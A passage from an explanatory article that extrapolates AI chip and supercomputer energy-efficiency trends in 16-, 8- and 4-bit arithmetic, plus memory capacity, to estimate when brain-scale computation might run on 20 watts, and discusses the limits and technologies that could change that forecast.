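Epoch AI found in October 2024 that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips had improved by about 40% a year, doubling every two years. Pilz and colleagues measured whole installations, including cooling and power conversion. Among AI supercomputers that ranked in the ten fastest at any time between 2019 and early 2025, they found that efficiency in 16-bit arithmetic rose by 34% a year (90% confidence interval 25 to 43%). Nearly all of the gain came from better chips, since little power was already being lost to cooling and power conversion.

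Epoch AI's earlier report, *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), gives a lower estimate of about 26% a year, with the efficiency of AI chips in 32-bit arithmetic doubling every three years. This estimate excludes the one-time gain from switching to shorter numbers and matrix circuits, which on average made a chip about eight times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 32-bit.

The time needed to reach 20 watts follows from compound growth:

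years = ln(625 ÷ 20) ÷ ln(1 + annual improvement)

At 40% a year the answer is 10.2 years, and at 34% it is 11.8, so a facility bought between late 2036 and 2038 would match the brain's 20 watts at the central rate. The confidence interval of Pilz and colleagues widens this to between 10 and 15 years. The same calculation for shorter numbers starts from Rubin's lower power figures:

| Format | Power now | Gain needed | At 40% a year | At 34% a year | Doubling every 3 years |
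|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 625 W | 31 times | 10 years | 12 years | 15 years |
| 8-bit | 143 W | 7 times | 6 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 4-bit | 71 W | 3.6 times | 4 years | 4 years | 6 years |

All of these gains are within the typical limit that Ho and colleagues calculated, though the uncertainty in their estimate means there is roughly a one-in-seven chance that 16-bit efficiency would stop improving before power fell to 20 watts. But the high rate would need a gain of about 3,100-fold in 16-bit arithmetic or 700-fold in 8-bit, both well beyond the limit. Even the 360-fold gain needed in 4-bit arithmetic is slightly too large.

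### What could break the extrapolation

Improvement in 16-bit efficiency may already have slowed below the trend. From the H100 in 2022 to Rubin in 2026, NVIDIA's rated 16-bit efficiency rose by only 5 to 12% a year. At that pace, it would take 29 to 75 years to reach 20 watts. AMD's MI455X is about twice as efficient as the H100, but that is still an improvement of only 21% a year. In 8-bit arithmetic, NVIDIA's efficiency rose by 28 to 36% a year, close to the trend. The 8-bit estimate of six to seven years is therefore more plausible than the 16-bit estimate of 10 to 12, provided that eight bits are enough for a brain-like program.

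Gains from shortening numbers will soon run out, because after four bits designers can halve the length only twice more before they reach a single bit. Further progress would have to come from the circuits, where the industry forecasts only modest improvement. Ho and colleagues cite a 2022 roadmap that projects that the spacing between transistors will shrink from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037 and gives a voltage of 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today. The capacitance of wires per unit length has stayed the same since at least 2007. If wires shorten in proportion to the spacing, the energy to charge one would fall by only about 40%.

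Simpler chip designs could improve efficiency further. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle, while a bare multiplier might need 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip's transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is about ten times the minimum. Removing all the excess and meeting the roadmap's targets would make chips about 17 times as efficient, which is roughly half the improvement needed with 16-bit arithmetic. The resulting chip would also be less flexible, because much of the extra circuitry lets a GPU run different programs.

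Progress could also be faster than the trend. Analogue chips that compute inside their memory would avoid many of the wires, and optical links would use less energy over long distances. The limit for conventional silicon does not apply to these technologies, so neither that limit nor the past record of GPUs helps much in predicting them.

The extrapolation covers only arithmetic, and memory has improved much more slowly. The Rubin GPUs that hold 100 trillion one-byte weights need 0.87 megawatts, more than 43,000 times the brain's power. Epoch AI found that the memory capacity of AI chips doubles about every four years. At that rate, the power needed to hold the network would take about 60 years to fall to the brain's 20 watts, even if each chip's power stayed the same. But chips have drawn more power with each generation. Rubin has 3.6 times the memory of an H100, but only 1.1 to 1.4 times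 as much memory per watt.
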